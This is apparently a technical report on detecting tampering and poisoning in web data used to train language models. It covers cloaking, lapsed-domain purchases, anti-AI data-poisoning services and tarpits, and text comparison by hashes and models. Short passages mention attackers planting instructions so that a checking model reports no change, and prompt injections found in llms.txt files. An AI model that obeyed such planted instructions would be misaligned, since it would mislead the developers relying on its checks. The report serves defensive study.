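Some evidence suggests that small factual edits can influence a model. In *IndustryLLM* (2026), a study of models for industrial purchasing, researchers trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model on the same documents, but corrected factual and logical errors in one copy's documents. The corrections made up about 2% of the text. The researchers then tested whether each copy preferred the erroneous or the corrected statement in 5,000 pairs, and found that the edits had shifted the preferences. They call this evidence suggestive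 because they did not randomise the order of the statements in each pair, and a model may favour one position. The edits also fixed errors rather than adding them, and there were far more of them than a typical attacker could make.

Similarity scores can also be used to rank changes, rather than to decide which pages to keep, so that people or slower programs inspect the most suspicious ones first. This works well when a new owner replaces everything at a lapsed domain, because the old and new pages have almost nothing in common and the page goes to the top of the list. But if an intruder changes a single digit, ranking by size puts that edit near the bottom, below thousands of new comments.

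A better ranking would be based on the type of change. The hash tree can find the altered passages, and simple rules can rank those with a new number, unit, negation or link address first. These rules catch small edits that similarity measures would miss, but they also flag every new price and date.

### Comparing versions by meaning

Language models can judge what an edit does more flexibly. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, contrasts ordinary text comparison, which highlights surface changes, with methods that align passages by meaning. In the HoH benchmark, a language model trained for the task found factual changes between Wikipedia snapshots better than the character comparison did. It worked best when the researchers also marked which words had changed.

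More detailed error rates come from translation checking, a related field. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested whether a small language model could find errors in translated farm machinery manuals by reading each translation alongside the English text. Programs had planted 5,332 errors across 24 languages, each in an otherwise unchanged passage. One error changed a service interval from 30 hours to 300, which is very similar to the false dose.

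Without special training, the model found 19% of the errors. After training on 17,295 examples, about half of them with planted errors, it found 91%:

| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| "Not" or another negation removed | 98% |
| Condition removed, such as "after cleaning" | 97% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 96% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 93% |
| Number changed | 85% |
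| Unit changed | 62% |

The checker does well on the edits that SimHash tends to miss, although Oksanen tested only removed negations, not inserted ones. Across three training runs, it found between 86% and 95% of the numbers that had become ten times larger, but only between 4% and 55% of those that had become ten times smaller. It would probably have flagged a change from "5 mg" to "50 mg", but might well have missed one from "50 mg" to "5 mg". The training examples had included numbers doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, and the model seems to have learned those changes more than a general way to compare numbers.

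A simple rule that compared the numbers and units in the two texts found every planted change to a number or unit. It also flagged 38% of 432 edits that kept the meaning, compared with 13% for the model. These edits were designed to be hard for such a rule: they all changed how a number or unit was written, for example by using a decimal comma instead of a point. On unmodified translations, the rule flagged only 0.8% of passages. Together, the rule and the model found 97% of the errors other than removed conditions, but flagged 39% of the edits that kept the meaning.

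The results on real text were much less encouraging. The model flagged 20 of 500 unmodified Finnish passages, and Oksanen read those 20 and found that only one differed in meaning from the English. The other 19 alerts came from normal Finnish ways of expressing an obligation or a prohibition. Human translators often rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning, but the model was trained mostly on pairs in which the planted error was the only difference.

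*SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) found a similar gap between artificial and real differences. The researchers collected 224 pages from the Swiss government's websites, each in English, German, French and Italian, and had people mark the words that differed in meaning between the English version and each of the others. The differences ranged from slight shifts in wording to whole paragraphs missing from one version. Models then scored every word, and the researchers measured how well those scores agreed with the human annotations, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

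A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task scored between 78 and 82 on an older benchmark of artificially combined sentences, but only between 1 and 5 on the government pages. No language model that the researchers prompted or trained for the task scored above 7.4 on those pages. The human annotators also agreed with each other only partly, with agreement scores between 44 and 65.

A simpler method did better, with scores of up to 25.6. It uses a model that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and looks for the most similar word in the other text:

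difference(a) = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between a and any word in the other text

A word with no close counterpart gets a high score, so this method should detect an added or missing paragraph. It may miss a changed dose, because "5" and "50" play the same role in the sentence and could have similar vectors.

These scores probably understate how well language models could detect tampering in 2026. The models that Wastl and colleagues tested on the government pages, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, and some of their failures were formatting errors, such as returning the wrong number of scores for a long page. Comparing two versions of a page in the same language should also be easier than comparing translations, because most sentences will be identical and a hash tree can remove them first, leaving only the changed passages for the model to read. Neither study tested this,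 so it is unclear how much better a current model would do.

Attackers can adapt to a language model as well. They can try different wordings on a similar model until one passes, or plant instructions on the page for the checker to report no difference. Such instructions would not affect a fixed rule that compares numbers, which is a good reason to keep one alongside the model.

No comparison can show why somebody made a change, even if the model never misreads the change itself. Oksanen notes that manufacturers sometimes change a translation on purpose, for instance after feedback from a particular market.

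## How can tampering be told from ordinary change?

A checker can't determine why somebody edited a page, but it can estimate how likely the edit is to be tampering. This requires knowing how often pages change for harmless reasons and which features are more common in malicious changes than in harmless ones.

### How often pages change

The chance that a page has changed since it was last fetched depends on how long ago that was. From one day to the next, the text of most pages stays the same, as Sielinski found for pages that AI search services cite. Popular pages can change much faster. In *The Web Changes Everything* (2009), Adar, Teevan and colleagues crawled 55,000 pages at least hourly, choosing them to reflect what people visited. A large portion changed more than once an hour, though parts of the pages stayed the same.

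Many pages change over several years. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) summarises two older studies of web references in academic writing. Jones and colleagues (2016) found that more than 75% of the references pointed to content that had changed since the citation. Massicotte and Botter (2017) put the share at about 50% for doctoral theses and dissertations.

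Two crawls of the same part of the web may have little text in common. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two editions of a collection of texts from South Slavic websites. On average, 82% of the texts in the second edition were not in the first. The Croatian web changed least, with 76% new texts.

This 82% shows how often a checker would have no earlier copy of a text to compare. It is not a rate of change, because it also counts pages that the crawler had never visited. Some of the second editions were about twice as large as the first. When a crawl doubles in size, at least half of its texts will be new even if nobody has edited anything.

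### Failed downloads that look like changes

Sometimes a page seems to have changed only because the download didn't capture its content. Servers often send the status code 200, which means success, with something other than the page, such as an error message, a test to keep out bots, or an empty frame that a script is supposed to fill. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program that doesn't run scripts. About 60% came back with a 200, and roughly a fifth of those didn't contain the page's main content.

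To measure how much this distorts estimates of change, Zhang used ExpertQA, which pairs expert-checked claims with the web passages that supported them in 2023. A language model judged whether each page still supported its claim in October 2026. When Zhang counted every HTTP 200 response as a successful download, 21.9% of the sources that had supported their claims no longer seemed to. Excluding the failed downloads lowered the figure to 5.8%.

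Of the 274 sources that seemed to have lost their support, 217 were failed downloads. These returned error messages, unrelated pages or parked domains (unused addresses that show a placeholder) in 96 cases, bot tests or refusals in 73, and empty or incomplete pages in 48.

The 5.8% understates how much the pages changed, since an owner can rewrite most of a page without removing the one passage that supports a claim. It also leaves out the 47% of claim-source pairs whose pages were dead, blocked or otherwise impossible to fetch. A language model labeled which downloads had failed, and a check of a sample suggested that it mislabeled too many good ones.

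A checker should therefore look for failed downloads before it looks for tampering. Zhang found that three simple rules work fairly well. They reject a page if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, if the server redirects the request to the site's homepage, or if the page resembles what the site sends for an address that doesn't exist. In the checked sample, these rules caught 79% of the failed downloads and wrongly rejected about 6% of the good ones.

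But a page that fails these tests can also be evidence of tampering. If the hospital's domain lapses, a new owner may show a placeholder for months before putting up a false medicine page. It is sensible to leave the placeholder out of the training data, but a checker that also deletes the record of it loses an early sign that the domain has changed hands.

### Ten altered pages in a million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer fetches a million pages and has an earlier copy of each. Since the earlier fetch, 300,000 pages have changed, and attackers tampered with 10 of those.

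An exact hash flags all 300,000. A classifier that catches 99% of tampering and wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes does much better, but it still makes about 3,000 false alarms (1% of 299,990) to find the 10 altered pages. The table also shows what happens if the classifier makes fewer mistakes:

| Check | Altered pages found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 10 | 299,990 | 1 in 30,000 |
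| Classifier, wrongly flags 1% | about 10 | about 3,000 | about 1 in 300 |
| Classifier, wrongly flags 0.1% | about 10 | about 300 | about 1 in 30 |
| Classifier, wrongly flags 1 in 30,000 | about 10 | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |

The classifier has to be this accurate because there are 30,000 harmless changes for every malicious one. A false alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for small changes of meaning. Oksanen's translation checker flagged 4% of unmodified Finnish passages, which would mean 12,000 false alarms.

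How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with them. If a person spends five minutes checking each one, 3,000 alarms take 250 hours. But a developer who only wants to keep altered pages out of the training data can drop every flagged page without checking it. This removes 0.3% of the million pages, which is very little given that the developers of Olmo 3 kept only about one document in eighty. Dropping every page whose hash has changed would remove 30%, and these would be the pages that owners keep up to date.

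False alarms are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to find out whether an attack has happened or to warn the hospital, because they need to know which 10 of the 3,010 alarms are real.

### Systems that detect malware and phishing

Security researchers have built systems that classify changes to websites, but they built them to detect attacks other than tampering with AI training data. *Relevant Change Detection* (2014), by Borgolte and colleagues, presents one called Delta. It extracts the changes between two versions of a site using a fuzzy tree difference, which compares their tree structures and allows approximate matches. A machine learning algorithm then groups similar changes from different sites.

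The grouping reduces the work because an analyst can examine one group instead of every page in it. If intruders add the same malicious script to 500 forums, the 500 changes should end up in the same group. Delta analyzed more than 26 million pairs of website versions from a four-month period and identified previously unknown malware campaigns, including one that targeted sites running the forum software Discuz!X.

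Intruders often put phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords, on legitimate websites they have broken into. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) detects these pages without an earlier copy of the site, by comparing a suspect page with the site's homepage. It assumes that a site's own pages resemble each other and that a phishing page looks different.

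DeltaPhish makes this comparison with two classifiers and combines their scores. One uses 11 features of the HTML. For most of these, it collects a set of items from each page, such as link addresses, style sheets, image addresses or words in the title, and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. It also checks whether the suspect page links to the homepage and whether both pages are in the same language. The other classifier compares screenshots of the pages by their colours and edge directions.

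Corona and colleagues tested DeltaPhish on 1,012 phishing pages and 4,499 legitimate pages from compromised websites. It detected more than 99% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the legitimate ones. When the researchers simulated attackers who rewrite a page's HTML to avoid detection, DeltaPhish still detected more than 70% of the phishing pages.

These are the error rates of the classifier in the million-page example, but phishing pages made up 18% of the test set. The test produced about 1,000 correct alarms and at most 45 false ones, so around 96% of the alarms were right. If 10 pages in 300,000 were malicious, only about one alarm in 300 would be right at the same error rates.

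The comparison with a homepage could still help with new pages, which have no reference copy. It would find a casino page that an intruder had added to the hospital's site, but it would miss a false dose because none of the 11 features covers the main text. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" leaves the links, styles, images, title and language unchanged, and one extra digit hardly affects a screenshot.

Delta and DeltaPhish work because malware needs code that runs in the visitor's browser, and a phishing page has to look like the site it imitates. Corona and colleagues rely on this resemblance to defend against evasion, because an attacker who changes a phishing page's appearance makes it less convincing. A false sentence needs no code and no particular appearance, so it can look exactly like the sentences around it.

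Even pages with obvious signs of tampering can stay online long enough for a scraper to collect them. Corona and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set up vulnerable websites and watched what intruders did. Blocklists, which browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites, took about twelve days on average to add the intruders' phishing pages. A developer who checks a blocklist only on the day of the crawl will miss many of these pages, and could catch more by checking again a few weeks later.

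### The search for bought domains

Carlini and colleagues looked for past split-view attacks by searching Conceptual Captions for domains with both changed images and a new registration date. They required both signs because each is common on its own and usually harmless.

Exact hashes gave the three matches described earlier. When the researchers compared the images by appearance instead, only the squatter's domain, which showed adverts, still matched.

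For LAION-400M, the researchers had only embeddings of the original images, which are lists of numbers that summarise what each image shows. They compared these with embeddings of copies downloaded in April and August 2022, and counted an image as changed if the similarity was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By April, 175 million of the roughly 400 million images had changed, and by August, 183 million had. About three quarters of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image.

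Owners probably replaced far fewer images than this. If 175 million images had changed at a steady pace in the five months after the dataset's release, about 140 million more should have changed in the next four, but the count rose by only 8 million. A threshold of 0.99 is strict, so resizing or recompression may account for much of the difference.

The researchers could not inspect millions of domains by hand, so they examined a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still had their original owners, some were for sale, and none appeared malicious. They concluded that they had no evidence of an attack on LAION-400M.

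That is only weak evidence that nobody carried one out. If 3,000 of the domains were a random sample of the 4.2 million with changed images, finding no malicious ones would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about one in 1,000 being malicious, or some 4,200 domains. Carlini and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attacker would need only a handful.

Besides break-ins and dishonest owners, the search could have missed other attacks:

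- An attacker can design replacement images to resemble the originals in a perceptual comparison.
- An attacker may have put the original images back before the researchers downloaded them.
- A server can send altered images to some visitors and the originals to others (cloaking).
- In Conceptual Captions, the search ignored domains with ten images or fewer.

It also covered only image datasets, so it says nothing about whether anyone has tampered with web pages to influence a language model.

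### What a change of ownership adds

The search for bought domains illustrates how a second signal can reduce false alarms. A signal is informative if it is much more common among malicious changes than among harmless ones, and the ratio of the two rates measures how much it adds:

ratio = share of malicious changes with the signal / share of harmless changes with the signal

In the million-page example, suppose half of the malicious changes are on domains that have changed owners since the reference copy was made, and one in 200 of the harmless changes are. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.005, or 100. If the developer investigates only alarms from domains with a new owner, the 3,000 false alarms fall to about 15 and the 10 real ones to 5. About one alarm in four is then real, instead of one in 300.

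This means the developer misses the five pages that intruders or existing owners altered. The calculation also assumes that the classifier is no more likely to flag harmless changes on domains with new owners than on others. In practice, new owners often replace everything on a site, which makes even harmless changes look suspicious, so more than 15 false alarms would remain.

Domain registration records can be misleading because a brief lapse in registration can look like a change of owner, as it did twice in the Conceptual Captions dataset. A record also covers a whole domain, so it can't show who controls a particular site on a free hosting service, where thousands of unrelated people may share one domain name.

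### The same new text on many sites

A second useful signal is the same new passage appearing on many unrelated sites. A new sentence on the hospital page alone could have many explanations, but if the identical sentence appears on 200 other sites between two snapshots, somebody has probably distributed it. A developer can look for this by hashing each paragraph and counting how many domains gained each hash since the last snapshot.

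Many of the matches will be harmless. News sites publish the same agency reports, and a software update can add the same cookie notice to thousands of sites. Matching changes to facts are also ambiguous. If many hospital websites change the dose they list for a medicine in the same month, the most likely explanation is that a regulator revised it. A new dose on only one site would be more suspicious.

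In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) report finding both kinds of pattern, identical text and mass-produced but varied text, in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The Slovak part holds 26.5 million documents from 96 snapshots between 2013 and 2024. They gave a language model tools to query the dataset and asked it to find systematic defects and write a rule to select each one. A native speaker then judged samples of the selected documents without knowing which rule had picked them.

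For comparison, the researchers also showed the model fixed samples of documents. In a sample containing only documents with at least 100 near-duplicates, the model found an advertising widget that somebody had injected into pages on unrelated sites. Counting shared passages should reveal this pattern.

The largest defect was a content farm of machine-generated pages under two domains of a free hosting service. Its 1,408,437 documents, on 2,851 sites, made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words. The native speaker judged 74% of 19 documents sampled from the farm to be defective, compared with 8% of 25 documents chosen at random from the whole dataset.

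The farm was almost absent before 2022 and began to grow quickly late that year. At its peak, in the snapshot labelled 2023-06, it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents. Its share then fell, but it was still present in the last snapshot. A separate group of adult spam pages peaked around 2020 and then almost disappeared, falling from 0.53% of the documents in older snapshots to 0.06% in the eight most recent.

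FineWeb2's duplicate filter missed the farm's pages because they had almost no near-duplicates, and its language filter accepted them as good Slovak. Stricter settings would have increased the farm's share of the dataset, because 87% of its documents would have passed but only 52% of all the others. An attacker could likewise evade a count of identical passages by having a language model reword a false claim for every site.

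The number of pages at related addresses and their sudden appearance revealed the farm. Comparing old and new versions of each page would not have revealed it, because new pages have no old version. The farm was probably built to attract visitors from search engines, as such sites usually are, rather than to influence language models. It still shows that a single source can supply more than a third of a snapshot in one language without triggering the usual filters.

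Šuppa and colleagues turned their rules into tests that raise an alarm if a defect becomes too common in a later version of the dataset. The tests run on all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, but they are only reliable for the dataset as a whole. On single snapshots, natural variation set off all seven tests. A small attack also wouldn't set them off. An average Slovak snapshot has about 276,000 documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be less than 0.1% of it.

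### Changes to old, stable passages

A page's history can help detect an attack on a single site. If a paragraph about dosage has stayed the same through ten earlier comparisons while the time in the menu has changed in every one, a change to the paragraph is much more surprising than another change to the menu.

A simple estimate puts numbers on this. If a passage has changed in k of n earlier comparisons, the chance that it changes in the next one is roughly:

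(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 1/12, or about 8%, for the dose paragraph and 11/12, or about 92%, for the time in the menu. The estimate treats all gaps between fetches as equally long and equally likely to contain a change, so it is useful for ranking changes but not as an exact probability.

Most changes to old paragraphs are probably corrections or updates by the page's owner, so a surprising change is not necessarily suspicious. On a page with 50 stable paragraphs, a change to one of them is quite ordinary, but it is more suspicious if nothing else on the page has changed. A hospital that revises its advice may also rewrite the explanation, add a source or update the date of the last review, whereas an intruder who wants to avoid notice may change only one digit.

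But an intruder can change the review date too, and an honest employee may forget to update it. This signal also needs a long series of earlier copies, which new pages don't have. None of the systems described here was tested on a false fact planted in an old paragraph, so it is unclear how often this signal would be right. For the hospital page, a developer could also check other sites, and treat the new dose as suspect if the regulator's page still lists the old one.

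## What can be learned when scrapers fetch the same page at different times?

Suppose two scrapers fetch the hospital page in the same month, and one stores "5 mg" while the other stores "50 mg". The hospital may have revised its advice between the two fetches, or an intruder may have altered the page. The server may also be cloaking, which means sending different versions to different visitors, so the page may not have changed. The times and places of the fetches can make some of these explanations much less likely.

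Sometimes the scraper causes the difference between two captures. Common Crawl cut off responses at 1 mebibyte before March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 mebibytes since then. A long page captured before and after that change may seem to have gained text that was there all along.

### How often two copies should differ

The simplest model of ordinary change assumes that a page changes at random moments, at an average rate of r changes per day. Divide the time d between two fetches into n short steps. The chance of a change in any one step is about rd/n, so the chance of no change at all is (1 − rd/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rd) as the steps get shorter. The two copies therefore differ with probability:

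P(copies differ) = 1 − exp(−rd)

If a page changes once a month on average, r is 1/30 per day. For fetches a week apart, the probability is 1 − exp(−7/30), or about 21%. The table gives the results for other pages and gaps:

| Average time between changes | 1 hour apart | 1 day apart | 1 week apart | 30 days apart | 1 year apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | 63% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
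| 30 days | 0.14% | 3.3% | 21% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 7.9% | 63% |

If a page changes about once a month, a difference between copies fetched a year apart is no reason to suspect tampering. A difference between copies fetched an hour apart is more suspicious, because ordinary edits would produce a difference in only about one in 700 such pairs.

To use the model, a checker has to estimate r from earlier fetches. If x of n comparisons showed a change and every gap had length d, the share without a change is an estimate of exp(−rd), which gives:

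r ≈ −ln(1 − x/n) / d

Suppose a year of weekly fetches gives 52 comparisons, 11 of which show a change. The formula gives an average of about 29 days between changes. Dividing 364 days by 11 gives 33 days, which is too long because this method counts two changes in the same week as one.

The model fails for pages updated on a fixed schedule. If the hospital updates its page on the first of every month, two copies fetched a week apart will differ about 23% of the time, close to the 21% that the model predicts. But a given pair will differ only if the first of the month falls between the two fetches, so the average helps little in judging a particular pair.

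The model also fails for pages that change on every load, because two copies can differ even when they are fetched at almost the same time. The checker can find the parts that vary by fetching such a page twice within a few seconds, then apply the model to the rest.

A single average rate for many pages can be badly wrong too. If half the pages in a dataset change every day and the other half never do, the average rate is one change every two days. For a gap of a week, the model would predict changes on 97% of pages, although only about 50% would have changed. Estimating a separate rate for each page, or even for each passage, is better.

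### Dating a change

Suppose a scraper fetches the hospital page every Monday and finds "5 mg" on 3 August and "50 mg" on 10 August. Somebody changed the dose during that week, but these two fetches don't show exactly when.

A second scraper's copy may narrow down when the page changed. If that scraper stored "5 mg" on 8 August, the change happened between 8 and 10 August, and the hospital has two days of server logs to search instead of seven. If the domain changed hands on 9 August, the new owner becomes the obvious suspect. This reasoning assumes that the fetch times are accurate and that the server would have sent both scrapers the same page.

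A sequence of fetches can also miss an alteration. Suppose an intruder changes the dose for two hours and then restores it. A week has 168 hours, so one randomly timed fetch per week has a 2/168 chance of catching the alteration, or about 1.2%. Daily fetches would raise this to about 8%. To be certain of catching it, a scraper would have to fetch the page every two hours, or 84 times a week.

If no fetch falls within those two hours, the alteration can't get into a dataset built from the same fetches. If the scraper does fetch the page while it shows "50 mg", the copies from the previous and following weeks will both show "5 mg", so the altered copy will stand out. A developer who waits for one more fetch before training can find the altered copy and use a neighbouring one instead.

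Comparing copies fetched at different times can also reveal frontrunning, where the attacker times the edit to the snapshot, as long as somebody fetches the page again after moderators restore it. The copy that differs may only contain an honest mistake that the site later corrected, but a developer wouldn't want to train on that either. Fetching the page again doesn't help against a permanent alteration, because the next copy will contain it too.

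### How often Common Crawl returns to a page

All of these comparisons need at least two copies of the same page. Common Crawl has published more than 90 snapshots since 2013, but it does not fetch every page each time.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimated how much successive crawls overlap. The three researchers work for Common Crawl, and their data covered 51 of its crawls from 2020 to 2025. They treated the web as an urn with two kinds of contents: a persistent core, which every crawl reaches, and a remainder, which the crawler samples and which gradually disappears. The expected share of one crawl that reappears in another is:

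overlap = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^Δt

Here κ is the size of the core, c is the share of the remainder that each crawl reaches, α is the share of the remainder that survives one unit of time, and Δt is the time between the crawls. For Common Crawl, the fits gave κ ≈ 0.4 and c ≈ 0.78. Two crawls made very close together in time should therefore share about 87% of their contents, and the overlap should never fall below 40%.

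But these figures are for domains, not pages. A crawler that returns to the hospital's domain may not fetch the page about the medicine again. When Paris and colleagues fitted the same model to individual addresses in the German Academic Web, an archive of university websites, the persistent core was only about 6%.

*ClueWeb22* (2022), which describes a dataset of ten billion pages from a commercial search engine's crawl, also counts the overlap between two successive Common Crawl snapshots. About 85% of the domains in the July 2022 snapshot were also in August's, close to the 87% from the urn model. But only 104.3 million pages were fetched successfully in both snapshots, which is 4% of the 2.6 billion fetched in August and an even smaller share of the 3.1 billion fetched in July.

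A crawler can return to more of the same pages if it starts from the same websites each time. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimates that each crawl of the German Academic Web captured 46% of the addresses it could have reached, and that 73% of addresses survived from one year to the next. At those rates, about 34% (0.46 × 0.73) of the addresses in one crawl should turn up again in a crawl a year later. The researchers warn that an address can survive while its content changes substantially.

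A developer is much more likely to find an earlier copy of a page by searching all of Common Crawl's earlier snapshots instead of just the previous one. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 479 million of that month's 2.10 billion pages, or 23%, were at addresses the crawler had never visited. In December 2025, the share was 36% (*December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025). An earlier copy may therefore exist for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the pages in a snapshot, though some of the earlier visits may have failed. If consecutive snapshots still overlap as little as they did in 2022, most of these copies are more than a month old.

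The gap between captures tends to be longest for pages that rarely change, like the hospital's. Common Crawl's crawler estimates how fast each page changes and fetches slow-changing pages less and less often (Common Crawl, 2026). This saves effort, and a slow-changing page accumulates fewer ordinary changes during a long gap. But if somebody alters the dose on the hospital's page, the next capture may come many months later, and the change can then be dated only very roughly.

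Some copies are also hard to find. In Search Engine Journal, a website owner describes a page that Common Crawl had captured in only one of its last 12 crawls. The crawler had found the page through a newsletter link and stored it under an address with tracking codes, so a search for the ordinary address could miss it. A checker should remove such codes before matching addresses.

### Fetching from several places at once

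When two fetches made seconds apart return different content, ordinary changes to the page are unlikely to be the reason, so a checker can compare such fetches to look for cloaking.

A server can recognise a crawler by the name that the crawler sends with each request, or by the network the request comes from. To find out whether either affects the result, a checker can request the page at almost the same moment under two names and from two networks. One name is the crawler's and the other is an ordinary browser's. One network is the crawler's and the other is a home internet connection. The four results show what the server probably responds to:

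| Crawler's name, crawler's network | Browser's name, crawler's network | Crawler's name, home network | Browser's name, home network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 5 mg | 50 mg | 5 mg | The server goes by the name |
| 50 mg | 50 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | The server goes by the network, or somebody is altering traffic on the crawler's connection |
| 50 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | The server requires both signs of a crawler |
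| 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | No cloaking, or the server recognises all four requests |

A site may detect that a program is not a browser if it sends a browser's name but doesn't run scripts, so the checker should use a real browser for those requests.

Repeating the fetches helps rule out coincidence. Suppose the hospital is testing two layouts and sends each visitor one at random. With two fetches under each name, there is a one in eight chance that both crawler requests get one layout and both browser requests get the other. With five under each name, the chance of such a split falls to one in 512.

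A consistent difference can still have an innocent cause. Many websites limit how many requests they accept from one address, so a crawler may receive an error page where a reader receives the article. Others refuse AI crawlers on principle. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI, reports that more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block them by July 2025. The checker should therefore discard refusals and error messages before comparing the pages. Using a crawler that poses as a browser also raises an ethical problem, because it may obtain a page that the owner has refused to give it.

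Location can matter for technical reasons too. In 2026, Common Crawl tested from five places on three continents whether the top million web hosts supported IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Testing from one place was enough to estimate the overall rate, but not to fully assess 5,530 of the hosts. The test checked whether connections worked, so it doesn't show how many hosts send different content to different places.

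A website can also address AI systems without cloaking. Some owners publish a file for language models, named llms.txt, that few people open. Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found that a few contained prompt injections, instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them. Since a server can send everyone the same file, comparing different visitors' copies would not reveal the injections.

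### Tools that feed junk to crawlers

Zhang and colleagues examined two kinds of tool that some opponents of AI use to serve false pages to crawlers. A crawler tarpit serves a crawler an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time and bandwidth. A data-poisoning service supplies text and code that looks normal but is factually or logically wrong, in the hope that a developer will train on it.

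Poison Fountain is a data-poisoning service. Website operators set up their servers to recognise requests from crawlers and forward them to the service, which generates a new response every time. Annotators checked 322 of its documents and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or a program with broken logic, in 68% of them.

The researchers also studied two tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine. Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, a simple statistical method that imitates the word sequences in a sample. The sentences look plausible at first but make no sense as a whole. Iocaine returns pages of titles, word strings and links. When the researchers crawled their own copy of Iocaine, they found more than four new addresses per request on average, and still had 5,053 left to fetch when they stopped after 1,500 requests.

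To find out whether such output reaches training data, Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit posts and comments for addresses where tools like these were running. They found 173 candidates and kept eight that people had publicly identified as serving generated content. They then looked up each in Common Crawl's index, downloaded every archived page and checked whether it contained the tools' output.

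Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl recorded 704 captures from three of the eight sources, containing 564 distinct documents. A Nepenthes maze accounted for 511 captures and 495 documents. A blogger's tarpit accounted for 179 captures but only 55 documents, because it reused the same pages under many addresses. The Poison Fountain feed had 14 captures, all different.

The total depends heavily on which addresses the researchers counted. They left out 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no post in their data had disclosed those sites. All three captured sources also belonged to the tools' developers, so the figures don't show how many ordinary websites send junk to crawlers. If a hospital's server had forwarded crawlers to Poison Fountain, the false text would have been stored under the hospital's address, and this search would probably have missed it.

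Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the filtering steps behind several public training datasets and tested how much of the tools' output survived. DCLM-baseline in the table is the dataset from the DataComp-LM study:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
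| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. The filters responded to format instead of accuracy. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the archived pages from the blogger's tarpit. When the researchers rebuilt the tarpit's page format with their own generated text, 91.9% of the pages survived, but removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs cut this to 16.4%.

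The researchers tested code with the filters behind StarCoder2, a family of language models that write programs. The filters accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. This test assumed that somebody had first uploaded the programs to a public repository, since StarCoder2's training code comes from repositories, not from Common Crawl.

At least one junk page has made it through the whole process into a released training dataset. Two 2025 crawls captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and a search of the parts of FineWeb drawn from those crawls found one of them. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. One page among more than 443 million documents is far too little to affect a model.

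Comparing copies over time is of little use here. If a page was false when a crawler first captured it, the reference copy is false too, and a later fetch of the same text will match it. A tarpit also keeps producing new addresses, which have no reference copy.

Poison Fountain's pages change constantly, so a checker would notice a difference but might attribute it to ordinary variation. Fetching a page twice a few seconds apart is a better test, because on most pages the article stays the same while adverts or timestamps vary. An article that is entirely different each time probably comes from a generator. If the server sends junk only to crawlers, fetching the page with a browser at the same time should return the real page.

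### Requiring several observers to agree

A developer could use these comparisons to keep a page only if at least two of three scrapers, each with its own network and identity, get the same extracted text. If a server cloaks against one scraper, or somebody intercepts one connection, the other two copies can still match, and the developer can use their text instead of the altered version.

The timing of the observers' fetches determines what else the rule catches. If all three fetch the page at once, they all receive any alteration that is online at that moment. If each fetches it at its own random time during the week, a two-hour alteration has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of reaching at least two of them, compared with a 1 in 84 chance of being collected by a single randomly timed fetch.

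When fetches are spread out, ordinary edits to the page can also make the copies differ. Suppose the three fetches are a week apart and the page changes once a month on average. All three copies match only 63% of the time, so a rule requiring all three to match would discard more than a third of such pages. Accepting two matching copies out of three would discard only about 4%, if the page never returns to an earlier version. But when the hospital makes a genuine correction just before the last fetch, this rule keeps the outdated version.

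Two more observers would add almost 4.3 billion fetches to a snapshot the size of Common Crawl's for August 2026. Checking only the pages that survive filtering would reduce this to about 54 million, if about one page in eighty survived, as with Olmo 3. But these fetches would happen later, so more pages would have changed for ordinary reasons.

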